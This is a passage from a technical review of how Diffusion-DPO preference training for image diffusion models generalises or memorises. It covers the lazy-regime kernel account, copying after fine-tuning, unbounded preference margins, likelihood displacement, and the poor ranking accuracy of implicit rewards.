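Bonnaire and colleagues also analysed a two-layer network simple enough to solve. Training changes only the second layer, while the first keeps its random starting weights. The loss is then quadratic in the trained weights, and gradient descent separates into independent directions, each with its own speed λ. After training time τ, the weights in each direction have covered a fraction 1 − e^(−λτ) of the distance to their final value. With speeds of 1 and 0.01, for example, the weights have covered 99 percent of the distance in the fast direction by τ = 5, but only 5 percent in the slow one.

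In a large network of this kind, the directions that affect the loss fall into a fast group and a slow group. Learning along the fast directions lowers the error on both training images and new images, and its speed does not depend on the number of training images n. Learning along the slow directions lowers the training error further but raises the error on new images. When the network has many more parameters than training images, the slow speeds are proportional to 1/n, so doubling the dataset doubles the time before the network overfits.

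According to Favero and colleagues, the slow directions contain local patterns around the training images. At low noise levels, the perfect denoiser moves any input near a training image straight towards that image. Most of this pattern is specific to the sample and confined to a small region around each image. They show that kernel regression, which predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs, takes time at least proportional to n to fit these patterns. The same relation held in experiments with small networks, even when their features changed during training, a case the kernel theory does not cover.

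Bonnaire and colleagues' theory covers simplified models. It assumes Gaussian data and a limit in which the numbers of dimensions, images and parameters all grow large, and part of the derivation uses a heuristic method from statistical physics. For realistic networks, the linear relation is an experimental finding. The number of steps also depends on the optimiser. Bonnaire and colleagues trained their face models using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, while preference training usually uses Adam or a similar method. On synthetic data, Adam produced the same two stages in far fewer steps.

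*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) argues that the linear relation largely explains why large diffusion models rarely copy their training data, because copying would take longer than any reasonable training budget allows. It recommends studying what models learn before copying begins.

### Fine-tuning as regression on the base model's features

Preference training starts from a network that has already learned from a very large set of captioned pictures. Jiang and colleagues use this to explain why PGD, which amplifies the effect of a lightly fine-tuned model during sampling, scores better than Diffusion-DPO. Write θ₀ for the base model's weights and Δ for the change made by fine-tuning. If Δ is small, then

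ε̂(θ₀ + Δ) ≈ ε̂(θ₀) + J · Δ

where J contains the derivative of the prediction with respect to each weight, at the base model. As long as J stays nearly constant, training is a linear regression whose features are these derivatives. Researchers call this the lazy regime. The change in the prediction for a new input z is then a weighted sum over the training inputs zᵢ:

Σᵢ K(z, zᵢ) · αᵢ, where K(z, zᵢ) = J(z) · J(zᵢ)ᵀ

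Training determines the coefficients αᵢ. The neural tangent kernel K measures how similarly the base model's predictions for the two inputs respond to changes in its weights. If these responses are similar for a fox in the snow and a wolf in the snow, training on foxes will also change the model's predictions for wolves. Im and Li's analysis of language models applied the same principle to the last layer of a network.

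In this regime, the preference data determine only how to combine features that the base model already has. Jiang and colleagues consider those features reliable because they are a stable property of the base model. Long training with large learning rates can change the weights enough to change J, and the network may then build new features around a small dataset. On this account, a short run followed by amplification should generalise better than a long run.

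Jiang and colleagues offer this as an interpretation in a paragraph of discussion and do not prove it. They do not report how much J changes in Diffusion-DPO or where the lazy regime ends. A model in this regime could also still overfit. The base model has far more weights than Pick-a-Pic has pairs, so a linear regression on its features could, in principle, fit every label, including the careless ones. To avoid this, training must stop early or the shared preferences must lie in directions that training learns quickly.

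In one of two relevant experiments, they fine-tuned SDXL for 300, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 steps and varied the guidance weight w. Scores rose until w was about 6 and then fell, but fell less for models trained for fewer steps. This fits the kernel account, but a shorter run also changes the model less, so the same w moves the sampler a shorter distance from the base model.

The other experiment scaled the change in weights instead of the change in predictions, giving a single network with weights θ₀ + α(θ₊ − θ₀), where θ₊ are the fine-tuned weights. If the model were exactly linear in its weights, this would give the same result as PGD with w = α. The merged network beat SDXL's PickScore on 87 percent of Pick-a-Pic test prompts, compared with 79 percent for PGD and 72 percent for Diffusion-DPO. The weights can therefore move well beyond the fine-tuned model without ruining the images, which suggests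 that the linear approximation is useful. The different scores also suggest that the merged network and PGD are not equivalent, although they may have used different strengths.

Jiang and colleagues' expansion shows that small departures from linearity can grow. If curvature shifts a fine-tuned model's prediction by 0.001 at some pixel, it makes the merged network and PGD differ by 0.03 at that pixel when w = α = 6.

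The preference loss creates another difficulty for the kernel account. Regression on fixed numerical targets can settle at a finite solution, but the Diffusion-DPO loss for a pair with one label has no finite solution, so it does not keep training inside the lazy regime.

*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* reports that larger learning rates delay copying of training images and improve the quality reached before it starts, whereas Jiang and colleagues warn that larger rates encourage overfitting. Both claims can hold if large steps make individual images harder to fit but also move the weights away from the base model's features sooner. A fine-tuned model could then lose what the base model had learned without copying any training images.

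### Copying after ordinary fine-tuning

Copying is rare in large base models. Gu and colleagues cite a search through 175 million images generated by Stable Diffusion that found only 50 memorised training images. Fine-tuning on a small dataset makes copying much more common. Their 2023 experiments used Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, with either the same prompt for every image ("a picture") or a prompt that named the class. The table gives the percentage of generated images that were copies.

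| Training method and prompts | 400 images | 500 | 800 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, class named | 46.89 | 38.79 | 20.46 | 10.67 | 0.21 |
| All weights, same prompt | 21.95 | 20.63 | 7.30 | 2.85 | 0.06 |
| Adapter of rank 1,024, class named | 8.77 | 2.07 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adapter of rank 256, class named | 5.22 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) leave the original weights fixed. For each adapted weight matrix W, training learns two thin matrices B and A, and the network uses W + BA. The rank is the number of columns in B. For a 1,280 by 1,280 matrix, an adapter of rank 16 trains about 41,000 numbers instead of 1.6 million. At rank 16, Gu and colleagues found no copies of training images when the training set had 500 or more images.

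The number of trained parameters does not fully explain why adapters copied less than full fine-tuning. For a matrix of that size, an adapter of rank 1,024 would have more parameters than the matrix itself, yet adapters of this rank still copied far less. Adapters often modify only some of a network's layers, which may account for some of the difference, and the learning rate may also have contributed.

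Naming the class in the prompt also increased copying, roughly doubling it at 400 images and nearly quadrupling it at 1,000. In a more extreme test, Gu and colleagues trained a new model on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and gave each image its own label, which let the network link each label directly to one image. More than 65 percent of the model's output was copies, compared with none for the model without labels.

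Later work extends these findings to longer training. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 8,192 captioned images for 262,144 steps. The training and held-out losses fell together at first, then separated when copying began. At 8,192 steps, the generated images were still about as diverse as the dataset. Favero and colleagues report that when they fine-tune Stable Diffusion, the training time before copying begins also grows linearly with dataset size. *Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models Through Thermodynamic Singularity* (2026) describes fine-tuning a CIFAR-10 model for 50,000 steps. All the samples shown were copies after training on 100 images, and none were after training on 20,000.

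Researchers who study copying often induce it by training a model repeatedly on the same images. Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 2,500 captioned images for 500 passes. The experiments in *On the Memorization of Consistency Distillation for Diffusion Models* (2026) repeated each of 200 image–prompt pairs ten times, alongside other data, to make Stable Diffusion 1.5 memorise them.

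Adapters still copy training images that are deliberately repeated. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) duplicated chosen images in an adapter's training data to make the adapter memorise them. It warns that someone could publish such an adapter and cause other people's models to reproduce copyrighted pictures.

### What carries over to preference training

Diffusion-DPO builds its updates from ordinary denoising gradients. The directions a network learns quickly depend largely on its architecture and inputs, so the early phase should resemble ordinary training, with widely shared features changing first. Later, the loss concentrates on pairs the model still ranks badly. These are likely to include mislabelled pairs and unusual choices, and the model can fit many of these labels and choices only by learning something specific to them.

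Typical runs also show each image far fewer times than the experiments that produce copies. Jiang and colleagues trained for 2,000 steps with 2,048 pairs each, which is about five passes over Pick-a-Pic v2. The dataset has about 237,500 winning images, so each appears as the preferred image about 17 times on average. Adapters, which developers do use for preference training, should reduce the risk of copying further. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper on Stable Diffusion 3, describes applying Diffusion-DPO with rank-128 adapters, for 4,000 steps on a model with 2 billion parameters and 2,000 steps on one with 8 billion.

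Some features of preference data increase the risk of memorisation. Pick-a-Pic has about four winning images per prompt, so a prompt narrows the possibilities much more than a class name does. The total number of images may therefore overstate how well each one is protected from memorisation. Some images also appear in many pairs. Small purpose-built datasets, such as the 300 spelling pairs that Reddy and colleagues used, are close in size to those on which full fine-tuning produced many copies.

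The push away from dispreferred images changes the result of very long training. SFT minimises its loss by denoising the preferred images as well as possible, which leads the model to copy them. Minimising the Diffusion-DPO loss does not require copying. Denoising errors cannot fall below zero but have no upper limit, so this loss can approach zero if the errors on dispreferred images keep growing, even if the errors on preferred images never fall.

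Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, show why this matters for copying. Suppose the model's average denoising error on a training image x*, given its prompt and the highest noise level T, is at most e. From pure noise, the prompted guess at the clean image then lies within a distance r of x* with probability of at least about

1 − [(1 − ᾱ_T) / ᾱ_T] · e / r²

The guarantee depends on the size of the error on an image, not on whether it is lower than the error on another image, so it weakens if Diffusion-DPO raises the error on the preferred image. Guidance strengthens the influence of the image x* on the model's guess. If μ is the average training image and γ the guidance scale, the guided guess is close to μ + γ(x* − μ). At the first sampling step, a scale of 7.5 therefore puts the guess about 7.5 times as far from the average as x* is. This result for guidance describes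 an idealised network that makes the best possible predictions for its data distribution.

Jiang and colleagues observed a failure of this kind in a toy experiment. They trained a small diffusion model on eight clusters of points, then labelled four as preferred and four as dispreferred. When β was large, Diffusion-DPO reduced the probability of both kinds of points, and long runs collapsed onto part of the distribution. SFT on the preferred clusters remained stable and covered all four. Excessive Diffusion-DPO training may therefore be more likely to degrade output than to produce copied images.

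A model can also memorise the labels without memorising the images. To rank a training pair correctly, it needs only some detail that distinguishes the two images, even if it can't generate either of them. The labels in Pick-a-Pic v2 amount to about 900,000 bits, far less than the images or the network's weights. Label memorisation could therefore begin long before the model copies images, and the experiments on copied images would not detect it. The two-timescale theory makes it plausible that the model learns a shared preference first, but no published result appears to establish either timescale for Diffusion-DPO.

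No published study appears to have measured how often a diffusion model copies its training images after preference training. The closest test used language models that complete code. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) gave models the beginning of a training example and checked whether they completed it almost exactly (*Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*). To exclude easy guesses, they counted a match only if a control model trained without the test examples did not produce it too.

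Pappu and colleagues compared two ways of using preference data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns from the data, and the generator rarely reproduced that data. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO, trains the generator directly on the preference pairs, and this made reproduction more likely. Most examples memorised during earlier fine-tuning remained memorised after reinforcement learning.

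Diffusion-DPO trains directly on the preferred examples, so it may carry more risk of memorisation than methods that use a separate reward model. The analogy with language models trained using IPO is loose, because IPO aims for a fixed margin and language models give exact probabilities. A test for memorisation of images would need a control model, because many Pick-a-Pic images came from models related to those that researchers fine-tune, and a base model might produce a similar image for the same prompt without having seen the original.

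## The case that the loss fits the pairs and misses the preference

Neither learning theory nor the research on memorisation guarantees that Diffusion-DPO generalises. Critics make four arguments that the loss can fall without the model learning a preference that holds beyond the training pairs. These concern the size of the margin, the two errors used to compute it, the images missing from the data, and how implicit rewards carry over to new cases.

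### A margin with no upper limit

When a pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can make the penalty for leaving the reference model ineffective. Suppose people always prefer image A to image B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's score r must then exceed B's by an infinite amount. The optimal model multiplies each image's reference probability by exp(r/β), where β is the weight of the penalty, and an infinite difference divided by β is still infinite. The optimal model therefore never produces B, however large β is.

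People rarely all prefer the same image, but a small dataset can make it look as if they do. If 80 percent of people prefer A and three of them vote, all three choose A about half the time. With a single vote, the observed preference is always 100 percent, and one time in five it favours the less popular image. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) also concludes that, on datasets with two responses per prompt, the model overfits regardless of the strength of the KL penalty.

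Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the problem with three options and three comparisons, in which A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. DPO learned to always choose A at every value of β they tried. They also warn that DPO drives an option's probability to zero if it never wins. Such options are common when there are many possible outputs and few comparisons. According to Li and colleagues' Diffusion-KTO paper, about three quarters of the images in Pick-a-Pic never won.

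A separate reward model offers some protection, because in practice it underfits. Its scores stay finite, so the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO skips the reward model and loses this protection. As a remedy, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed IPO, which replaces the logistic loss with

[ h − 1/(2β) ]²

where h is the log ratio of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one. If the reference model produces two images equally often, IPO's optimum produces the preferred one 62 percent of the time at β = 1 and 99 percent of the time at β = 0.1. DPO's optimum produces it 100 percent of the time at both.

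The proof assumes that the model can set each image's probability independently, but a real network shares its weights across pairs. If two similar pairs have opposite labels and the network cannot distinguish them, their best margin is finite. In a model linear in its weights, margins grow without limit only if a change to the weights can raise at least one margin without lowering any. Disagreement among raters makes such a change harder to find, but one may still exist because a diffusion model has far more weights than Pick-a-Pic has pairs. Keeping only pairs on which raters agree, as Ma and colleagues did for their scoring model, would make such a change easier to find.

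Random noise also makes a pair harder to fit. Each time a pair comes up, training adds new noise at a random level, so the network cannot fit the pair just by learning one particular input. But the label stays the same, so more noise draws will not correct a wrong label. In a typical run of five passes over the data, the model also sees each pair at only about five noise levels.

Early stopping is a more direct protection, because the margin grows more slowly as it gets larger. If only the sigmoid factor changed during training, raising the margin from 5 to 10 would take more than 140 times as long as raising it from 0 to 5. Adam partly offsets this slowdown by enlarging small gradients, but a short run still ends far from the optimum, where the margin is infinite.

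However, it is hard to know when to stop training. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* warns that validation loss is an unreliable guide because it is only loosely related to the quality of the model's output. The right stopping point can also differ between pairs. According to *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024), training can reach a degenerate solution on pairs with similar responses while it still underfits more distinct pairs. The unbounded margin is therefore a serious objection to long training, but it does not show that a short run fails to generalise.

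### Errors that rise on both images

Limiting the margin alone would not keep the model near the reference. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the ratio between the probabilities of two responses but not either probability itself. Diffusion-DPO has the same weakness because its loss depends only on the difference between the changes in two denoising errors. In runs with Stable Diffusion 1.5, Fu and colleagues saw both errors rise while the margin grew.

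These errors affect generation because the sampler follows the network's noise predictions. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that a larger error on dispreferred images steers the sampler away from them. A larger error on preferred images should steer it away from those too.

Fu and colleagues derived a condition that prevents this. They multiply g_l, the gradient of the dispreferred image's error, by a weight λ. To a first approximation, one small step then lowers the preferred image's error in proportion to

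‖g_w‖² − λ · (g_w · g_l)

If g_w · g_l is zero or negative, pushing the model away from the dispreferred image cannot raise the error on the preferred one. If it is positive, the step is safe only when

λ ≤ ‖g_w‖² / (g_w · g_l)

Diffusion-DPO always uses λ = 1. In the earlier example, this raised the preferred image's error by 0.08 units and widened the gap between the errors by 0.28. Lowering λ to the limit in that example, about 0.93, leaves the preferred image's error unchanged and still widens the gap by 0.25. A slightly smaller λ can therefore keep the preferred image's error from rising while widening the gap almost as much.

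Computing the full gradients for every pair would take too much memory and time. Diffusion-SDPO, the method Fu and colleagues built on this condition, uses the gradients with respect to the network's output instead. For a squared error, these are proportional to the differences between predicted and true noise. Writing u_w and u_l for these differences, the weight is

λ = (1 − μ) · ‖u_w‖² / (u_w · u_l)

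The constant μ, between 0 and 1, is a safety allowance. The exact limit also depends on how the weights affect the two outputs, which Fu and colleagues do not measure during training. A fixed μ protects the preferred image only if it is large enough to allow for this effect. The guarantee covers only small steps on one pair at a time, so updates from other pairs in the batch can still raise the error on that pair's preferred image.

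Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO-style Diffusion Aligning Frameworks*, raise the opposite concern. The loss can also fall when both images become more probable, provided that the preferred one gains more. A model could then produce distorted or violent images more often than before, even though raters rejected them. Wu and colleagues add a term to the loss that is meant to penalise any rise in a dispreferred sample's probability above its reference value. (With the sign printed in the paper, the term would reward the rise instead.)

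The evidence comes from D3PO, a related method in which the model generates its own pairs and a reward model labels them. The log ratio of the dispreferred samples kept rising in runs with three reward signals. But the average log ratio over a model's own samples is its KL divergence from the reference, which is never negative and grows as the model moves away. Some of the rise may therefore come from measuring samples that the changed model produced. The result does not establish that Diffusion-DPO makes the dispreferred images in a fixed human dataset more probable.

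### Likelihood displacement in language models

Researchers have studied the drop in the likelihood of preferred outputs more closely in language models. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses. Since probabilities add up to one, other responses must become more likely.

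To find out how little it takes to cause displacement, the researchers trained models on one prompt at a time with single-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03 on average. Much of the gain went to harmless variants such as "yes". When they trained OLMo-1B, a smaller model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained. Displacement also made safety training counterproductive. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusing unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate on a benchmark from 74.4 to 33.4 percent.

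The cause they identify is similarity between the two responses. A language model has an output vector for each word, and training moves the model along the difference between the vectors for the preferred and dispreferred words. "No" and "Never" share a negative meaning, which largely cancels in the difference, and what remains can point towards "Yes". For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity by

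h_w · h_l − ‖h_w‖²

where h_w and h_l are sums of the model's internal representations of the two responses. This is the expression from Fu and colleagues' analysis at λ = 1, with its sign reversed and representations in place of gradients. Removing the pairs with the highest scores prevented the loss of refusals, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

Another proposed cause of displacement, besides similarity within a pair, is interference between responses with related meanings. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that one gradient step on a single pair made the preferred response more probable, but a step on a whole dataset made many preferred responses less probable. They attribute the decreases to this interference. The single-prompt experiments show that displacement can occur without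 such interference, although interference may add to it. Displacement also occurs on test data, as *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports.

Losing probability on one wording does not matter if equally good wordings gain it, so the harm depends on which responses gain. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, interpret displacement as smoothing, in which the model spreads its probability over more responses. They link this to better performance at following general instructions, where many answers are acceptable, but find that questions requiring specific knowledge benefit from concentrating probability on fewer responses. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) similarly notes that DPO tends to damage performance on mathematics and reasoning, where few answers are correct.

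Some reported cases are also milder than they sound. In *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, the implicit reward of preferred responses first rose under DPO and then fell to about +2, while that of dispreferred responses fell to −25. A reward of +2 means the preferred response is still more probable than under the reference model.

Most image prompts resemble general instructions, since many different pictures would suit "a fox in the snow". A diffusion model could assign less probability to one good picture and more to others. But denoising errors, unlike probabilities, have no fixed total, so they can rise on every image at once. If the error rises on the labelled pairs and also on other good pictures for the same prompts, the model has become a worse denoiser. The two error curves that Fu and colleagues tracked cannot rule this out, because they cover only the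 labelled images.

### Images missing from the data

A fixed dataset also leaves most of a model's possible output unconstrained. Suppose the data compare only images A and B, and the DPO loss is lowest when the model generates A three times as often as B. A model that generates A, B and a third image C 60, 20 and 20 percent of the time has the same loss as one that generates them 3, 1 and 96 percent of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a similar example for IPO. Kim and colleagues prove more generally that multiplying the probabilities of all the responses in the data by the same factor, and distributing the remaining probability in any way among other responses, leaves the DPO loss unchanged.

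The reinforcement learning objective behind DPO does distinguish between the two models, because it averages over the images that each model generates. If the reference model produces A, B and C equally often, the KL divergence is 0.15 for the first model and 0.91 for the second. DPO has the same optimum when the data cover everything the reference model can produce. Without that coverage, the DPO loss has many other minima, and the KL penalty no longer distinguishes between them.

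Theoretical guarantees for DPO weaken for the same reason. They depend on a concentrability coefficient, which measures how much more often a model produces some response than the data source does. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* explains that DPO's guarantee requires the data to cover every model that training might produce. Even with plenty of data on good responses, an overestimated score on a rarely tested response can draw the model towards it. More cautious methods need the data to cover only the good model they are compared with. The paper's method trains several models on separate parts of the data and favours responses they agree on.

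Pick-a-Pic lacks many of the flawed images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 produces. It also contains no images from the fine-tuned model, which may have developed new faults.

Shared weights are the main reason to expect sensible behaviour outside the data. A theorem by Kim and colleagues shows that a gradient step leaves a response unchanged if it never appears in the data. But the theorem ignores links between responses, and in their single-pair experiment a response similar to the preferred one also became more probable. The coverage argument therefore shows that the loss alone does not determine what happens outside the data. Whether the effect there is good or bad depends on which responses the network treats as similar.

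High noise also improves coverage. A perfect denoiser can easily tell the two 32-by-32-pixel images apart at t = 500, but at t = 1000 their noised versions are centred only about 0.17 standard deviations apart. Training on one image at that level therefore covers nearly the same inputs as training on the other. Poor coverage is thus mainly a problem at middle and low noise levels, once the sampler has begun to settle on a particular picture.

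### How implicit rewards rank new cases

The last argument is that a generator's implicit reward and a separate reward model may generalise differently when ranking new pairs, even if they learn from the same pairs with the same logistic loss. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the two using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained on one of three preference datasets at a time, then tested on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets.

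On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit reward model and the implicit reward were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52 percent of experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90 percent. Across all the tests with shifted data, the implicit reward trailed by 3 percent on average and 7 percent at most. It also fell behind when Lin and colleagues changed only the prompts or only the source of the responses.

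They then used each kind of reward to label new responses for more rounds of DPO on Gemma-2B. An initial round had raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 from 5.9 to 10.1 percent. Two additional rounds raised it further, to 13.9 percent with the explicit reward model but only 11.1 percent with the implicit one.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, propose that the cause is how the reward is computed. An explicit reward model applies a linear function to the network's internal representation of the whole response, so if the network represents two responses similarly, training on one also changes the score of the other. An implicit reward instead depends on the probabilities of the particular tokens (words or parts of words) in the response. Raising one token's probability can lower that of another that would fit in the same place,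 so training on one answer can reduce the reward of a paraphrase.

They prove an extreme version of this for single-token responses when only the network's last layer is trained. Each token has its own row of weights in that layer, and the DPO loss changes only the rows for tokens in the training pairs. The implicit reward therefore ranks pairs of unseen tokens with exactly 50 percent accuracy, even when it fits the training set perfectly. An explicit reward model can rank such pairs correctly if the internal representations separate good responses from bad ones.

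An experiment with full training gave an even clearer result. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2 percent of the time, which means they almost always ranked disagreement higher.

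On ordinary preference data, the differences were smaller and did not always favour the explicit models. The table gives average accuracy for six language models.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit (%) | Implicit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Held-out pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Reworded or translated responses | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
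| Mathematics | Held-out pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics dataset | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | General chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit reward did worse when the wording changed but the task stayed the same, and it did as well or better when the task changed. Its reliance on tokens explains the first result, but Razin and colleagues do not explain the second.

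They also tested three other explanations for the gap, and none accounted for it. The first was that an implicit reward has a harder task, because it must learn to generate good answers as well as recognise them. To test this, they trained a model to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Its implicit reward identified valid routes with 99.3 percent accuracy, although the model could not generate a single one. The other two explanations were the use of a reference model and the use of representations from the middle of a response.

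This work complements the more optimistic theory of Im and Li, who showed that DPO can generalise to new prompts when the same answers are right or wrong. Razin and colleagues' theorem covers new answers, which might seem closer to new image pairs. Its prediction of 50 percent is also close to the 48 percent that Kang and colleagues measured for a released Diffusion-DPO model.

However, the proof does not apply to diffusion models, so the 48 percent result needs a different explanation. A diffusion model has no vocabulary and no separate row of weights for each possible image. It predicts noise at every position with shared weights, so training on one picture will usually change the implicit reward of another.

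A looser version of the argument could still apply. The implicit reward adds up squared errors over all positions in the image, so a feature that covers the whole picture has more influence than one in a small area. Suppose an extra leg covers 2 percent of a picture of a fox, and a shift in colour covers all of it. If both change the error by the same amount at each position, the colour contributes 50 times as much to the reward. Colour, sharpness and texture could then influence the reward for images as wording does for text. An explicit reward model such as PickScore first reduces the picture to a single vector, in which an extra leg can have as much influence as the sky. To test this, one could train a scoring layer on a diffusion model's internal features and compare it with the same model's implicit reward, using the same pairs for both.

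## Whether trained models handle pairs, prompts and users they have not seen

Kang and colleagues tested the same fine-tuned models on unseen pairs and on new prompts, with very different results. All five models in the table started from SD1.5. The accuracy column gives the share of 5,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic's validation set in which the preferred image had the higher implicit reward. The last three columns give PickScore win rates against the base model on three sets of prompts.

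| Model | Accuracy on unseen pairs (%) | Pick-a-Pic (%) | PartiPrompts (%) | HPDv2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, released version | 48.26 | 77.76 | 69.61 | 79.85 |
| Diffusion-KTO, released version | 50.68 | 80.84 | 71.69 | 80.55 |
| SFT | 50.72 | 79.96 | 70.47 | 79.85 |
| DSPO | 51.30 | 81.44 | 71.94 | 82.25 |
| Modified Diffusion-DPO | 60.12 | 89.96 | 84.25 | 89.30 |

If the pairs are independent, the accuracy of random guessing on 5,000 pairs has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 5000), or about 0.7 percentage points. Diffusion-KTO, SFT and DSPO are all within two standard errors of 50 percent. Diffusion-DPO is about 2.5 standard errors below 50 percent, and the modified version is 14 standard errors above it.

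The pairs are probably not independent. If they come from about 500 prompts, the number in the validation set Kirstain and colleagues described, there are about ten pairs per prompt. A correlation of 0.1 between results for the same prompt would raise the standard error to about 1 point, and Diffusion-DPO's shortfall could then be luck. The modified version would still be far above chance.

The modified version updates the reference model during training and puts more weight on high noise levels. Kang and colleagues also retrained ordinary Diffusion-DPO and report a PickScore win rate of 80.40 percent on Pick-a-Pic prompts, but they give no accuracy for it. The 12-point gap in accuracy may therefore come partly from differences between their training runs and the released model's.

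### What the win rates show about new prompts

Two groups have found similarly high win rates for the same released Diffusion-DPO model. Jiang and colleagues measured PickScore win rates of 76.4 percent on 424 Pick-a-Pic prompts and 67.3 percent on PartiPrompts, within about 2 points of Kang and colleagues' figures.

Both groups found a lower win rate on PartiPrompts, possibly because what the model learned from Pick-a-Pic carries over only partly to other kinds of prompt. However, SFT and Diffusion-DPO had similar losses in Kang and colleagues' results, where each method's average PickScore gain on PartiPrompts was a little over 60 percent of its gain on Pick-a-Pic. On HPSv2, a different score, SFT kept about 90 percent of its gain and Diffusion-DPO about 80 percent.

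The change therefore extends to prompts absent from training, whichever method produced it. But SFT never compares two images, so success on new prompts does not show that a model has learned from comparisons. PickScore was also trained on Pick-a-Pic choices, which limits what a high PickScore win rate can prove.

Small effects are less reliable. Kang and colleagues found that the released MaPO version of SDXL beat the base model's PickScore on 46 percent of PartiPrompts, whereas Jiang and colleagues measured 52 percent. A result within a few points of 50 percent can evidently depend on how the images were sampled.

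### Why accuracy can be near chance when images improve

One possible reason is random variation in the measurement, since an implicit reward depends on the noise level and the particular noise added to the image. Kang and colleagues do not state which noise levels they used or how many draws of noise they averaged over.

If a pair's margin is normally distributed across draws, and its average is a tenth of its standard deviation, a single draw has the same sign as the average margin 54 percent of the time. The average of 100 draws has the right sign 84 percent of the time.

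Disagreement between people lowers accuracy further. Suppose people split 70 to 30 on every pair, and each pair is labelled by one person. If the model's average margin favours the more popular image in 75 percent of pairs, the model has learned something about taste, but it agrees with only 60 percent of the labels. With one noise draw per pair, its measured accuracy would drop to 50.8 percent, about the same as the figures for Diffusion-KTO and SFT. With 100 draws, it would be 57 percent.

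Neither random noise nor disagreement can fully explain the results. Noise pulls accuracy towards 50 percent, so it cannot make a good ranking look worse than chance. If the result below 50 percent is real, something systematic must have caused it. For example, training might raise the denoising error on most images, and raise it more on detailed ones. If people slightly prefer detailed images, the implicit reward would then tend to be higher for the wrong image. Disagreement alone cannot explain a score near 50 percent, because PickScore and the modified Diffusion-DPO both predict people's choices better than chance.

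Average accuracy also mixes clear preferences with close ones. In an experiment in *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025), ImageReward scored four images per prompt, giving six pairs. DPO learned fastest and reached the best result on the pairs with the largest score difference, and learned slowly on those with the smallest. The paper suggests that small differences can fall below the noise in human judgments. But ImageReward supplied the labels in this experiment, so careless raters cannot have caused the slow learning. A model may learn little from close pairs even when their labels are right, and its accuracy on them is weak evidence of whether it recognises a clear preference.

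The two tests also use different images. A win rate compares the fine-tuned model's own images with the base model's, while the accuracy test uses other generators' images, many of which SD1.5 would rarely produce. *Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion* argues that training on such images can miscalibrate the reward.

A model can learn to generate better images without learning to rank other images. The SFT results fit this account, since SFT improved the model's images about as much as Diffusion-DPO did, but the model's ranking accuracy stayed at chance.

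### Diffusion networks can rank images

Diffusion networks may contain the information needed to judge images even when their accuracy is poor. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate scoring layer on the internal features of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using about 800,000 comparisons from HPDv3. They report that it ranked images much better than earlier scoring models built on diffusion networks, and nearly as well as leading ones built on vision-language models.

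Their training method allows for the loss of information as noise increases. The model gives each noised image a score, and the predicted probability that people prefer the first image is

Φ( (r₁ − r₂) / √(2v) ), with v = 2t² + 0.01

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the noise level t runs from 0 to 1. A score difference of 0.2 gives a predicted probability of 92 percent for clean images, 58 percent at t = 0.5 and 54 percent for pure noise. Liu and colleagues also add the same noise to both images in a pair.

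These choices also affect measurements of implicit rewards. Accuracy measured mainly at high noise levels could be close to 50 percent even if the same model ranked lightly noised images well. Their result suggests that chance-level accuracy comes from how Diffusion-DPO trains the network or how researchers compute a score from its denoising errors, rather than from a lack of relevant features. However, it is not directly comparable with Kang and colleagues' figures, because the network, training data and test pairs all differ.

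### Ranking accuracy in language models

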